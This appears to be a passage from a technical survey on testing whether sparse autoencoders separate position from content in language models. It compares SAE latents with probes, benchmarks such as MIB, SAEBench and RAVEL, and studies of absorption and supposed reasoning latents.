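A dictionary can have separate latents for position and item even when the two interact in the activations. Suppose the constant offset is (1, 1), a latent for A has the direction (1, 0), and a latent for position 2 has the direction (0, 1). These reconstruct all four activations exactly if the positional latent fires with strength 2 for A and 4 for B. The positional latent fires only at position 2, but its strength depends on the item. A test should therefore examine separately when a latent fires and how strongly.

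The same split works for the strength of a single latent, and it can identify latents that respond to a specific combination of item and position if the design includes enough of both. Suppose a latent has strength 1 for B at position 2 and 0 otherwise. In the two-by-two table, position, content and interaction each account for a third of its variance, so the latent looks like an even mixture. With ten items and ten positions, the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance of a latent that responds to a single combination.

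### Position and context in trained models

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied a split of this form to the layers of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, using about 6,400 text sequences. Their second factor is the whole sequence, which they call the context, rather than the individual token. Averaging a sequence's activations over its positions leaves mostly its topic, and these averages formed clusters by document. Because each sequence has different tokens at the same positions, information about individual tokens ends up in the remainder, along with any real interaction between position and context. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible.

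In GPT-2, the position effects lay close to a smooth curve, often a spiral, that occupied about 11 of the 768 dimensions. They were also nearly orthogonal to the context effects. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2 and BERT, below the value of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors. They describe this measure as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. The similarity was about 0.15 in BLOOM and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2, so the effects were much further from orthogonal in these two newer models. The values for BLOOM and Llama 2 varied greatly between layers, and a few layers may be responsible for the high averages.

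Even in GPT-2, the result concerns position and topic, and does not show that position is separate from token identity. It also does not show that an SAE would find the separation. In the earlier example, colours and shapes also had perpendicular directions, but SAEs still learned colour-shape pairs.

Neighbouring positions on the curve have similar vectors, so a decomposition shouldn't be expected to have one latent per position. A researcher can instead score each latent by the share of its decoder direction's squared length that lies in the 11-dimensional position subspace. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the expected share is 11/768, or about 1.4%. The share should be near 100% for a positional latent and near zero for a content latent.

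Song and Zhong also found signs that attention heads use the two parts separately. They split each head's attention scores into a part due to position alone, a part due to everything else, and cross terms. In their examples from GPT-2, the position part explained why some heads attend to neighbouring tokens, and the non-positional part explained why others attend to earlier copies of the current token. They did not intervene on the parts, so this is weaker evidence than a successful swap.

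### An exact case: GPT-2's input layer

Each activation at GPT-2's input layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so the interaction between token and position is zero. A complete table crossing 50,257 tokens with 128 positions has about 6.4 million cells.

Researchers ran this table through the SAE mentioned earlier, which was trained on 128 positions and used about 50 of its 24,576 latents to represent them. They identified these latents by averaging each latent's strength over all tokens at each position and taking the highest average as its position score. When they held the token fixed and varied the position, some latents fired at a steady strength, while weaker positional latents rose and fell, each over its own range. This is roughly how latents should behave if the SAE has separated position from content.

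The position score alone could be misleading, because a latent that fires on most tokens at every position would also score highly. Splitting each latent's variance would reveal such a latent, since hardly any of its variance would come from position.

Fifty latents may be able to represent 128 positions without losing information. Where the ranges of two latents overlap, their relative strengths can indicate a position more precisely than either latent could alone. A better measure of coverage than the number of latents is how accurately the positional latents together reconstruct the 128 position vectors.

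Beyond position 128, the SAE no longer separated position from content. Its reconstructions were worse than random vectors of a similar length. Positional latents fired as if the tokens were much earlier in the text. Token latents also became unreliable. For example, one that should have detected arrows such as "->" fired on the word fragment "leep". GPT-2 adds the same token vector at every position, so at this layer only the unfamiliar position vectors can have caused the change. The SAE's encoder had learned to separate content from the first 128 position vectors, but not from position vectors in general.

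SAEs for GPT-2's deeper layers, trained with the same limit, also had larger errors and more active latents beyond 128 tokens. The deterioration was worst in roughly the first four layers. Researchers who test such an SAE on longer texts may therefore mistake a limit of its training data for a general failure to separate position from content. Including longer texts in the training data might solve the problem.

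### What changes with rotary position encoding

Many newer models add no position vector. They use rotary position encoding, in which each attention head rotates its vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position before comparing two tokens. If q is the query vector of a token at position s, k is the key vector of a token at position t, and R(t) is the rotation for position t, the head computes

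(R(s)q) · (R(t)k) = q · R(t − s)k.

With rotary encoding, position affects attention scores only through the distance t − s between two tokens. Adding 100 to every position index therefore changes none of the activations, whereas in GPT-2 it would change all of them. In a model with rotary encoding, absolute position can matter only through the amount of text before a token.

The activations of such a model might contain little information about absolute position. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) tested this in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*. They used four small encoders, which read the whole text at once and learn by filling in missing words. One used rotary encoding, one used learned position vectors, and one used a learned adjustment for the distance between tokens. The fourth kept position and meaning in separate parts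 of the activation, with 48 dimensions for position and 720 for meaning. They then used linear probes to predict each token's absolute position and its position within its sentence or line. The table gives the range of R² over the layers, where 1 means perfect prediction.

| Activations | Absolute position | Position within the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 0.06–0.32 | 0.29–0.73 |
| Learned distance adjustment | 0.17–0.50 | 0.50–0.68 |
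| Learned position vectors | 0.24–0.99 | 0.20–0.80 |
| Separated model, position part | 0.89–0.99 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Separated model, meaning part | 0.18–0.44 | 0.42–0.76 |

With rotary encoding, the probes could barely recover absolute position. If an SAE trained on that model had no latents for absolute position, their absence would probably be correct. With learned position vectors, R² was above 0.8 in the first five layers but dropped sharply in the last. Lequeu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the training task, since predicting a missing word requires meaning rather than position. The right number of positional latents can therefore differ between layers of the same model.

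The separated model represents position within the sentence with meaning rather than with absolute position, probably because punctuation and grammar reveal it. A latent that fires near the ends of sentences therefore does not necessarily mix position and content. The meaning part also retained some information about absolute position, although the designers had given position its own part and the two parts could influence each other inside the network. Finding a little positional information in an SAE's content latents is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has failed.

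The results may not carry over to models that generate text. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because the amount of text visible to an encoder does not reveal a token's position. A generating model has access only to the preceding tokens, and their number is an indirect clue to absolute position. Song and Zhong found position effects in Llama 2, which generates text, even though it uses rotary encoding. By their measure of size relative to the activations, these effects ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2. SAEs trained on Pythia, which also uses rotary encoding, do not seem to fail on long texts as GPT-2's do. It is best to probe the layer in question before deciding what the SAE should have found.

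### The pointer test in MIB

A pointer does not depend on how the model encodes token positions, and it has a clear effect on the output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that try to explain a model's internal workings, tests whether a method can separate a pointer from the content it points to. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and offers the choices A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown).

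The hypothesis is that the model first determines the position of the correct choice, from 1 to 4, and then retrieves the letter at that position. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, position and letter can't be told apart, because D always comes fourth. The benchmark therefore pairs each question with counterfactual questions in which the position of the correct choice differs, the letters differ, or both do.

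Suppose that in the counterfactual question the correct choice comes second and has the letter P. The researcher runs the model on the original question and replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from the counterfactual run. There are three likely results:

- If the replaced part carries the pointer, the model should answer B, the letter in second place in the original question.
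- If it carries the letter, the model should answer P.
- If it carries neither, the answer should remain D.

The score is the percentage of replacements that produce the expected answer. Mueller and colleagues leave out questions the model gets wrong before any replacement.

The SAEs are public ones trained on general text. A supervised procedure chooses which of their latents to replace and which to keep, by learning a mask that maximises the score on training questions. The same procedure selects single neurons and principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Two other methods need no mask. One replaces the whole activation. The other, distributed alignment search, learns new directions from the training questions to maximise the score, so it serves as a supervised ceiling. The table gives the average score over the layers, with the best layer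 in brackets.

| Parts replaced | Pointer, Gemma-2-2B | Pointer, Llama-3.1-8B | Letter, Gemma-2-2B | Letter, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 95 (97) | 94 (100) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 84 (99) | 86 (100) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 57 (96) | 65 (99) |
| SAE latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 73 (90) | 80 (99) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 61 (100) | 77 (100) |

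A replacement can score well above zero for the pointer without transferring it. If the replacement has no effect, it still gives the expected answer when only the letters differ, because the pointer is then the same in both questions. If it transfers the letter instead of the pointer, it gives the expected answer when only the place differs. Either failure would score about 33% if the three kinds of counterfactual count equally, so an average of 51% is not far above the score of a failed replacement.

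At the best layer, SAE latents did worse on the pointer than any other method, including replacing the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation can work at a layer where the last token contains the pointer but not yet the letter, because there is nothing to separate. Neurons are a more informative comparison because they received the same supervised selection as SAE latents. In Gemma, the best score was 84% for neurons and 65% for SAE latents, so training the SAE had made the pointer harder to isolate.

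A shortage of training questions is unlikely to be the main explanation for these results. The benchmark has only about 100 training questions of this kind, which is very few for choosing among many thousands of latents, but the same test on grade-school science questions, with over 2,000 training questions, gave similar results. The best pointer scores there were 70% for SAE latents and 80% for neurons in Gemma, and 67% and 82% in Llama. The test does not show whether SAEs trained on multiple-choice questions would do better, as SAEs trained on the task did in the tests with supervised dictionaries.

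MIB also tests whether methods can separate the position of the repeated name from its identity in the indirect object task. Supervised directions separated the two better than whole attention heads did, but Mueller and colleagues report no result for SAEs.

### Attempts to isolate the pointer better

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. One team entered this part of it, with two extensions of distributed alignment search that use nonlinear functions during training. The more flexible one raised the average score for the pointer from 77 to 81% in Llama and from 78 to 81% in the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Nobody submitted a new result for SAEs.

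These gains raise the ceiling slightly but also make it less trustworthy. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The same concern applies to powerful probes. The original linear version is the safer reference for judging an SAE, because an SAE also describes activations as sums of directions.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single dictionary with many local ones. The method divides the activation space into thousands of overlapping regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it. It approximates an activation as the centre of its region plus a combination of that region's directions. With the same kind of learned mask, the method reached 80% in Gemma and 71% in Llama on MIB's pointer test, compared with 65% and 66% for SAE latents.

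The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Shafran and colleagues fitted their regions to the benchmark's training questions, while the public SAEs were trained on general text. They also took the other methods' scores from MIB but measured their own on the validation set, which has only 50 questions. Neurons still did slightly better, with 82% and 75%.

A more informative experiment on Gemma allowed the mask to select only the centres of the regions. The pointer score fell from 80% to 39%, close to the 33% expected from failure, while scores for a city's continent, language or country barely changed. Facts about cities thus depend on which region the activation is in, whereas the pointer depends on variation within a region. This might explain why SAEs do badly on the pointer. If the variation within regions is small compared with the distances between them, an SAE can reduce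 its reconstruction error more by representing the regions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could do so by enlarging the pointer's part of the activation and retraining the SAE.

### Pointer-like and value-like latents

Individual latents might represent pointers even if the mask doesn't select them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for such latents in three SAEs for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They call a latent value-like if it represents a fixed piece of information, such as Paris, and pointer-like if it supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever value the prompt supplies.

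The search for pointer-like latents used four tasks in which the prompt sets out what to do: repeating the word that followed an earlier sequence, giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words. A latent qualified if it fired at the last token on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and did so consistently across many versions of the prompt. Between 4 and 78 latents qualified for each combination of task and SAE. For value-like latents, a learned mask identified those needed to change a city's country. It selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents.

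The two sets did not overlap in any of the SAEs. In the ReLU SAE, about 20% of all latents were value-like, so by chance about 15 of the 78 pointer-like latents for the task with invented categories would have been value-like too. However, the selection methods may have contributed to this result. If a latent fires equally strongly on two prompts, swapping its activations between them changes nothing, so a mask is less likely to select latents that fire on nearly every prompt. Hoang and colleagues caution that the result applies only to the selected latents and does not show that the whole dictionary divides into two kinds.

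The pointer-like latents matter to the tasks. Removing 9 of them from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18%, while removing 9 other latents with similar firing rates and strengths left it at 94% on average. The selected latents mattered more than the controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, though removing them from the ReLU SAE reduced copying accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

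But these latents are probably not pointers in the sense of the multiple-choice test. A latent for "third choice" should fire on about a quarter of the questions, so the 90% rule would exclude it. If a latent fires on nearly every prompt, its firing can indicate that the model should copy something, but not where to copy from. The strength of the firing might indicate the location, but Hoang and colleagues did not test this.

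The study measured how removing each latent changed the model's scores for possible next tokens, and whether the change was similar across prompts. Of 239 pointer-like latents, counted separately for each task and SAE, only 3 changed the scores in a consistent direction, and another 3 had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of the rest were either diffuse or impossible to classify. Effects confined to a few directions were more common among the value-like latents with enough data, at 14 to 36%, but a single consistent direction was rare there too.

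This is expected if pointer-like latents support operations, since copying "apple" and copying "car" should favour different words. The common check of looking for words that a latent makes more likely is therefore also unsuitable for pointers. A test should instead predict the correct output separately for each prompt, as MIB does. The study covers one model and one layer, with at most 64 prompts per latent.

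### Criteria for a successful separation

Together, these tests suggest four requirements for an SAE that separates position from content:

1. Each latent depends on one factor. In a large crossed design, nearly all the variance of its strength comes from position alone or from content alone.
2. The dictionary covers both factors. The positional latents together determine the position, and the content latents together determine the item.
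3. Swapping one set of latents changes only the corresponding behaviour.
4. The separation also holds for combinations of item and position that played no part in training the SAE or selecting its latents.

None of these is sufficient by itself. Each latent in an SAE could depend on only one factor because the SAE has no positional latents and leaves position in its reconstruction error. If an SAE instead has a latent for every combination of position and item, its latents could determine both perfectly without separating them.

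The test should not always require each latent to depend on only one factor, because the model itself may combine position with content. If the interaction accounts for 7% of the variance of the activations, as in the small example, latents for combinations should have only a minor role. If it accounts for half, such latents may be correct, and the test should not penalize the SAE for them. When a model represents no absolute position, as may happen with rotary encoding, there is nothing to separate, and the test should use relative order or a pointer instead.

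At GPT-2's input layer, the correct result of a swap is known exactly. If a researcher takes the activation for "cat" at position 10 and replaces its positional latents with those for position 90, the result should be the token vector for "cat" plus the position vector for 90. The error is the distance from this sum. At deeper layers, the swap can be judged only by the model's behaviour. A pointer swap should change the place the model reads from but leave the letters of the original question intact. Exchanging the content latents must also change the letter but not the place.

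Testing unseen combinations can reveal an interaction that looked harmless. Suppose the researcher in the small example had never seen B at position 2. If position and content were fully separate, the other three activations would predict it:

(1, 1) + (3, 3) − (3, 1) = (1, 3).

The true activation is (1, 5), so the prediction is off by 2, although the interaction in each cell has a length of only 0.5. For SAEs trained on general text, researchers cannot easily control which combinations occurred in training, but they can withhold combinations when selecting latents. In the multiple-choice test, they could select latents using questions with some letters and test them on questions with others.

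### Confounds

The first token in the input often has a much larger activation than any other, which can distort every average that includes it. In a text of 128 tokens, if the first token's position effect is 50 times as long as each of the others, it contributes about 95% of the total squared length of the position effects. An SAE could then seem to represent position well with only a single latent for "first token". Researchers should leave this token out or report it separately.

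Position also predicts content in ordinary text. Documents tend to begin with titles or greetings, so a latent for greetings would look positional if every sample started at the beginning of a document. Starting each sample at a random point in the document reduces this problem. Lequeu and colleagues gave each text a random starting index during training, to train all positions evenly and make them independent of content. The same opening words could then have the indices 1 to 10 or 301 to 310. Researchers could also shift the indices this way when testing an SAE on a model with learned position vectors, although a model trained without such shifts may behave unusually. In a model with rotary encoding, shifting the indices has no effect on the activations.

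Replacing the text with random tokens removes the link between position and content. When Song and Zhong did this with BLOOM, they found the same smooth curve of position effects, so ordinary text cannot be the only cause of the curve. Another test is to shuffle GPT-2's position vectors. The average firing strength of the model's SAE latents normally rises and falls in waves along the text, and shuffling removes the waves, which suggests that the position vectors cause them.

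In models that generate text, moving an item to a later position also gives it more preceding text, so the position effect includes the effect of the additional context. Using many different preceding texts averages out the effect of their particular content, but not the effect of their length. Similarly, the fifth item in a list has both a higher list rank and a higher token index than the second. Varying the length of the introduction before the list separates rank from index, and using items with the same number of tokens keeps the indices comparable.

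## Using probes as the reference in ordinary language models

Researchers can know a token's position exactly and change it at will. Most properties of ordinary text, such as its topic or whether it is grammatical, are harder to determine. For these, researchers can label examples and train a probe on the activations to find out whether the model represents the property and roughly along which direction. They then use the probe in place of ground truth and check whether the SAE matches it.

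### The procedure

1. Choose a property and collect labelled examples with and without it.
2. Train a logistic regression on the raw activations. It learns a weight vector w and a constant c, and estimates the probability that an activation x has the property as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c)).
3. Test the probe on text that played no part in its training.
4. Change activations along the probe's direction and check that the model's output changes as expected.
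5. Look for one latent, or a few, that detect the property as well as the probe does on the same test examples.

The third step is misleading if the test examples closely resemble the training examples. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies whether models represent which of two events causes the other, pairs each question with its reverse and keeps each pair together in either the training data or the test data. It also trains a probe on shuffled labels, and that probe's accuracy should be no better than chance.

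For the fourth step, let v be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. Subtracting (v·x)v from the activation x removes its component along v. Adding (v·x′ − v·x)v instead replaces that component with the one from another prompt's activation x′. If v = (1, 0), x = (3, 1) and x′ = (−1, 2), the first edit gives (0, 1) and the second gives (−1, 1). *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses both edits. If neither has an effect, the model may not use the property, or the probe's direction may differ from the one the model uses. An accurate probe often tilts away from features that would interfere with it.

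The usual tool for the fifth step is a k-sparse probe, a logistic regression that can use only k latents. Researchers select the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, or those with the largest weights in an L1-penalised probe trained on all the latents. Both methods use the labels to select latents, so a good score shows that the dictionary contains suitable latents, but not that anyone could have found them without labels.

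### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues applied this procedure to a simple property, the first letter of a token. They used tokens made up only of English letters, with an optional leading space, so the text determines the label. Gemma-2-2B can name the first letter accurately even for long tokens, although it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer. Every word implies its first letter, so the property is part of a natural hierarchy, the condition that causes absorption in toy models.

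The prompts contain examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and end with an unfinished line about the token being tested. Each letter has its own probe, which takes the activation at that token as input. The main SAEs are from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. One or two latents usually stood out, and choosing latents by 1-sparse probing gave nearly identical results. No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse was true at high L0. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as z had their highest F1 at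 the lowest L0 values.

The latents influence the model's answers. The researchers set the latent for the correct letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this moved the model's prediction substantially towards the new letter, although the prediction changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others.

The token "short" gives an example of absorption. In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other tokens, so it contributes about as much of the S probe's direction.

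Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The model's answer therefore depended on the small part of this "short" latent that pointed towards S.

To measure how often this happens, they proceeded as follows.

1. Find the main latents for a letter by increasing k for as long as each additional latent raises the k-sparse probe's F1 by more than 0.03.
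2. Collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.

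The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens starting with S, the main latents miss 120 of them, and 40 of those pass the last step. The absorption rate is 4%, although the main latents miss 12% of the tokens. The other 80 misses may have a different cause, or they may be absorption that the test is too strict to count.

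The first step excludes harmless splitting from the count. One SAE for the input side of the model had separate latents for words starting with lower-case l and capital L. Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while further latents added less than 0.01 each.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own L1 and TopK SAEs for smaller models. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. The rates varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test ignores cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also stops working after layer 17 of 26, because by then the model has copied the letter to the last token, so changes at the original token have little effect.

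### A more sensitive absorption score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, replaced the intervention with a calculation that works at every layer. Let M be the main latents' total contribution along the probe's direction and A the sum of all positive contributions from other latents. If M is smaller than the activation's own component along that direction, the absorption score for the token is

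A / (A + M).

Otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the "short" example, M is zero, so the score is 1. If the main latent had fired weakly and contributed a quarter of the total, the score would be 0.75.

The score can also be high without any absorption. With the published settings, A includes every positive contribution from the other latents, however small, and excludes the negative ones. Suppose the main latent contributes 3, and unrelated latents contribute 0.05 in 40 cases and −0.05 in 38. If the reconstruction is exact, the activation's component is 3.1, so the token qualifies, and its score is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. The total of these small positive contributions should grow with the number of active latents (L0). But Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, so these contributions cannot explain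 that trend.

Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, a latent for female words fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the letter test to families of concepts. Among letters, it includes only those whose probe has an F1 above 0.6, which is sensible because an inaccurate probe is a poor reference.

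### Four other measures in SAEBench

SAEBench's *k-sparse probing* covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography or the programming language of a file. The researchers average each latent's strength over the tokens of a text, select the k latents whose averages differ most between the classes, and train a classifier on them.

*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, the training texts might describe only male professors and female nurses, so a probe for profession also learns gender. The researchers set the latents most relevant to gender to zero and test the probe on texts with all four combinations. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a probe trained directly on profession would reach 95%, the score is

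(0.74 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40.

*Targeted probe perturbation* uses several classes, such as five professions, with one probe for each. Zeroing the latents for "dentist" should harm the dentist probe and leave the others alone. If it lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the others' by 2 on average, the difference is 23 points, or 0.23. The score averages this difference over the classes. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, which would give good SAEs negative scores.)

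*RAVEL* tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity without changing the rest. The entities are cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). For example, a learned mask selects which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages the success rates for making the intended change and for leaving other attributes intact.

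| Measure | What it takes as the truth | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | One human label per text | Whether k latents predict the label |
| Spurious correlation removal | Two labels, assumed to be separable | Whether zeroing latents for one label removes it from a probe |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Several mutually exclusive classes | Whether each class has its own latents, judged by probes |
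| RAVEL | Facts about entities that the model gets right | Whether the model's answers change selectively |

Only RAVEL tests what the model itself does with the latents. The two tests that zero latents measure a probe's output, so they could give a perfect score for information that the model never uses. Chanin also found these two measures unreliable.

A RAVEL score needs to be well above 0.5 to mean much. Changing nothing would preserve the other attributes but fail to change the intended one, and replacing the whole activation would do the opposite, so either would score about 0.5. Supervised directions reached 0.87. Chanin measured 0.706 for a standard Gemma Scope SAE, and Matryoshka SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored between 0.73 and 0.74. Current SAEs therefore improve on 0.5 by somewhat more than half as much as supervised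 directions do. Their scores also depend on using a mask trained on 7,000 examples to select the latents, so they don't show that any single latent represents "country".

At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on all four measures and on absorption. For most other types, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse and the removal of spurious correlations less successful, even though reconstruction improved. Sparse probing scores differed little between SAE types, and all were much higher than those of probes on single coordinates of the activation, which averaged 0.65. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that latents separate labelled concepts better than neurons do. But neurons are a weak standard, much weaker than a logistic regression on the whole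 activation.

### SAE probes against logistic regression

If an SAE has a latent for a concept, a classifier that uses latents should need very few examples, because it only has to identify that latent, and it should also be robust to wrong labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

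Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would favour the SAEs. The researchers instead used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together, and compared the AUROC of the two choices on test data. With ample training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets when SAE probes were included, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

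SAE probes didn't help under difficult conditions either. The researchers reduced the number of training examples to as few as two, and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because validation data would be misleading with flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

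The last test used eight datasets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression here too. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, and it did not fire on the French translation of the phrase.

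An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used the last token. When they also took the maximum over all tokens, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. But once the baselines could also use all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

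These results are strong evidence that current SAEs add little to ordinary probes, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs recover the model's true features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of those features might give a classifier only a mild advantage. Labels such as "this headline appeared on the front page" surely involve many features, and a classifier would have to combine them whichever dictionary it used.

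### What the probe may be reading

A probe can predict a property accurately by detecting something correlated with it. One of the 113 datasets contains texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT. On this dataset, a latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. When the researchers applied their logistic regression probe to general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The latent and the probe agreed, although neither had detected AI authorship. Agreement with a probe is therefore less informative when the dataset contains correlates like this one.

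A probe can also succeed without the model having learned anything. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The words in the text can still be recovered from the random model's activations, and they are often enough to identify a topic or a language. The difference between the two accuracies is a better guide to what the model has learned than the trained model's accuracy alone.

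As Barez and colleagues note, some of the information a probe reads may be left over from earlier processing. For example, latents in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B still detect the first letter at the original token, but changing that token's activation in those layers barely affects the answer. An SAE without such latents would miss information that is present, but it might still describe everything the model later uses.

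Finally, a probe can combine several features, so its success doesn't show that the label corresponds to a single one.

### The test of supposed reasoning latents

The risk of detecting a correlate instead of the labelled concept is greatest for abstract labels. Several groups have reported "reasoning" latents on the grounds that these fire more strongly on worked solutions than on other text, but worked solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such latents respond to the reasoning or to the words.

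In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into web text. This significantly increased the activation of 45 to 90% of the latents. The 90% figure includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations from the three main models, 23 to 66% of the latents showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

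The researchers then examined 248 latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to hypothesize what each latent detects and try to construct two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its maximum on the reasoning examples. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to less than a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it found three of each. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

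Ma and colleagues also explain why sparsity might favour such cues. Suppose an activation contains a cue of strength 1, plus a varied remainder of length 1 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, each with a strength of about 0.1. Even with the correct dictionary, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.6 reduces every strength by 0.3 and sets weaker ones to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while only about 0.3% of the other directions remain active. The sparse code represents the cue and almost nothing else, although the cue accounts for only half of the activation's squared length.

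The token insertions are convincing evidence against the many latents that responded strongly. The second stage is harder to interpret, because a thorough search can probably find counterexamples to any imperfect detector. Running the same search on a supervised probe for reasoning would provide a standard of comparison. Ma and colleagues caution that reasoning may involve many latents at once, in which case we shouldn't expect any single latent to pass.

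A follow-up suggests that the label isn't the only problem. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. After they removed the cue words, one of these SAEs detected backtracking, where the writer abandons an approach and tries another, with a recall of 66%. Two SAEs with the same number of latents, trained on single-token activations from the same text, had a recall below 5%. The activations therefore contain information about backtracking beyond the cue words. But that information may be spread over a passage, so the result doesn't show that the token-level SAEs missed a feature present at any one token.

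### Did the SAE fail, or is the label not one feature?

When no latent matches a good probe, the SAE may have missed a feature, or the label may not correspond to one. Increasing k often helps to distinguish the two cases. Suppose 70% of words starting with L are lower-case and 30% have a capital, and the SAE has a perfect latent for each group. The lower-case latent alone has a recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82 for words starting with L, while the two latents together identify all of these words without error. The researcher can then train separate probes for lower-case and capital letters. If each latent matches its own probe, the original label was too broad and the SAE did not miss a feature.

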